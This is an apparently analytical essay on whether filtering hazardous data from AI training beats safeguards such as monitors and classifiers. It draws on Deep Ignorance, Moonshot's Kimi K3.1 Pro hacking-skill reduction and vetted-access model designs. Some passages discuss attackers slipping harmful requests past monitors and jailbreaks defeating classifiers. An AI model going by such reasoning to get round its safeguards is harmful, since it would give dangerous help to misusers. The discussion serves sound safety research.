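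One participant estimated that training a model with 6 billion weights on 500 billion tokens costs about $20,000, and that the cost rises in proportion to both model size and the amount of text. At that rate, training a model 100 times larger on 20 times as much text would cost $40 million. A proper comparison needs at least two such models, one trained on filtered text and one on unfiltered text. Only a few companies can afford this, and they have reasons not to publish the results.

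### When the model can look things up

Wei's point about tools would apply even to a perfect filter. A model that had lost every hazardous fact and nothing else could still find some of those facts again if it could search the web. To prevent this, a developer would have to monitor the model or train it not to look for them. One participant in the discussion took Wei's real objection to be that the developer doesn't need the filter if such safeguards work.

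This assumes that safeguards work completely or not at all. If instead one harmful request in a hundred gets past the monitor, and a filtered model gives useful help with only one in ten of those, then one request in a thousand succeeds, a tenth as many as without the filter. The real benefit would probably be smaller, because people who are good at evading a monitor may also be good at finding the papers the filter removed.

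*Deep Ignorance* presents the case for filtering as strongest for open-weight models, because their developers cannot rely on a monitor. But these developers are also the least able to stop users from supplying what filtering removed, for example by connecting the model to a search engine. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Filtering therefore protects best against information that is hard to find or takes long training to use.

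Another participant went further, arguing that a sufficiently intelligent model could work out any existing technology from first principles, because people once did. This is possible in principle, but the original inventors had laboratories, colleagues and years of work. Premise 3 requires the skill to be easy to regain, and the small models tested by Zhao and colleagues failed to reinvent nine of 20 textbook algorithms.

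### Kimi K3.1 Pro with and without security data

Moonshot AI has published the kind of comparison that Wei's post lacked, but for hacking rather than weapons. In October 2026 it released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes as Kimi K3 with much more post-training (the training that follows pretraining). Much of this was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success.

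*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities as Moonshot increased its training. The company traced the improvement to security-related text in the general training data and security tasks among the practice tasks. It removed both for the public release and kept the general coding tasks.

Maier infers that nobody deliberately trained the model to hack. That may be true, but if some of its practice tasks were about security, its hacking ability did not come from training on ordinary programming alone. Carlini and colleagues' account of Mythos Preview is therefore stronger evidence than Moonshot's account that general improvements are enough to produce this ability.

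Moonshot used an internal test of exploit development to measure the effect of the removal. The model received a short hint and a program with a recently disclosed vulnerability, and had three attempts to write a working exploit in a controlled environment. In *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, Constantin (2026) also gives Moonshot's figures for Kimi K3 and for V4.1-Flash, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

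| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the security data | 90.5% |

Rounded to one decimal place, the four percentages match 7, 17, 18 and 19 tasks out of 21, so the test probably had 21 tasks or a multiple of that number. If it had 21, removing the security data lowered the model's score by only two tasks, which could easily be luck. Moonshot concluded that filtering had reduced the model's offensive ability, which is plausible, but a test this small would be weak evidence for it.

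The improvement over Kimi K3 is much too large to be due to chance. On the same assumption, the version trained with security data solved 12 more tasks than Kimi K3 and the released version solved 10 more than Kimi K3, so most of the improvement remained after the removal.

Kimi K3 was weak at exploits when CAISI and its British counterpart tested it. If this was only because it lacked training material about exploits, its successor should have remained weak for as long as Moonshot kept that material out. Instead, the successor was better at programming and much better at hacking. This favours the explanation that Kimi K3 was just below the level of general ability at which the skill appears.

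The evidence is not conclusive, because Moonshot did not train Kimi K3.1 Pro from scratch. The model kept whatever Kimi K3 had learned about exploits, and more training on long tasks may have helped it use that knowledge. Moonshot's filter may also have missed a good deal of security material. A cleaner test would filter the pretraining data too, as O'Brien and colleagues did for biology.

### Did the coding survive?

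Kimi K3.1 Pro is still good at programming. Moonshot reports that it scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of practical coding tasks, compared with 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On Moonshot's own test of long coding tasks, it scored 61.2%, up from Kimi K3's 55.95%.

These scores compare the released model with its predecessor and its rivals, so they don't show whether removing the security data also reduced its coding ability. To measure that, Moonshot would have to compare the released version with the version trained on that data. Separate tests of finding, exploiting and repairing vulnerabilities would be useful, because defenders most need to find and repair them.

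Hacking and coding ability both improved in this release, so it doesn't show that a developer can separate the two. Showing that would require hacking ability to fall a long way while coding ability stayed about the same. The release doesn't show that they are inseparable either, since more thorough filtering might have had a larger effect.

When it announced the model, Moonshot promised to publish the weights by November 4. Anyone with the weights can test the released model, but outsiders can't repeat the comparison without the internal test and the version trained on security data.

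Moonshot had a more modest aim than removing the skill. In a statement quoted in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), it said it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". According to Maier, the company judged that Kimi K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. The removal also changed the ranking among open models. On Moonshot's test, the version with security data beat DeepSeek's model, but the released version did not.

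By this standard, a small reduction can be enough, and a model can meet it while still solving four out of five exploit tasks. The standard only limits how much a release adds to what is already available, so it becomes more permissive whenever a competitor releases a stronger model.

### Keeping the skill and limiting who can use it

Anthropic chose Constitutional Classifiers instead of filtering. These screen what users ask and what the model answers. Wei argued that they protect well against misuse, suit many kinds of threat and are easy to update when someone finds a new jailbreak. The model keeps all its knowledge, so Anthropic can block a dangerous question without giving up useful chemistry.

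The main criticism of these safeguards is that they need updating. Rathi and Radford describe a perpetual cat-and-mouse game in which developers add safeguards and attackers find ways around them, because the model still has the capability. Anthropic acknowledges that a sufficiently determined attacker may get past its safeguards, and that controlling what the model knows would be more robust. This doesn't contradict Wei, who objected to the cost of filtering, not its goal. A classifier strict enough to stop most attackers will also block some scientists doing legitimate work.

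The *Deep Ignorance* researcher suggested that a company train one model on filtered data and then make two versions of it. More than 99% of users would get a general version, which might know about as much biology as a first-year doctoral student. The company would train the other version further on the material it had filtered out and offer it only to people who had registered in advance, such as biologists.

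This would answer much of Wei's worry about science, because the people who need the specialist knowledge could still get it. But the company would have to decide who those people are. If a service has 100 million users and 1% need the specialist version, that means vetting a million people. A scientist at a well-known university could easily prove a legitimate need, but a student or someone at a small company might struggle to. Vetting also wouldn't stop a specialist who means harm or someone using a stolen account. The researcher acknowledged that the proposal assumes that a small group of scientists benefits from the knowledge and that the danger comes from the general public.

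The two-model plan works only if a filtered model can learn the missing subject when it gets enough data. The researcher expected that it could. But then anyone with the general version's weights who can collect the missing documents could train it too. A company can prevent this by keeping both versions on its own servers, but not if it publishes the general version. For an open-weight release, the protection therefore depends on how hard the missing material is to collect and how much training the model needs.

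Anthropic objects to filtering because it produces one model with one fixed set of capabilities. Its researchers have instead worked on confining dual-use knowledge to a removable part of the weights, as Shilov and colleagues did with biology. A company could delete that part for most users and keep it for those it had vetted, without training the model twice. If biology, chemistry and computer security each had a separate removable part, a single training run could yield eight different models. A vetted virologist, for example, could use a version that kept the biology but not the hacking skills.

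The public version would still lose some ability in neighbouring subjects, as Shilov and colleagues' model did. But the people most affected could apply for the full version, so the loss would matter less than if it were permanent for everyone.

Vetting is hardest to justify in computer security, because almost every organisation that runs software has a legitimate reason to look for flaws in it. Moonshot argues that open-weight models help more organisations look for these flaws, including those with old systems that get little attention. Those organisations may be the least likely to apply for access to a restricted model, or to have anyone on staff who would qualify.
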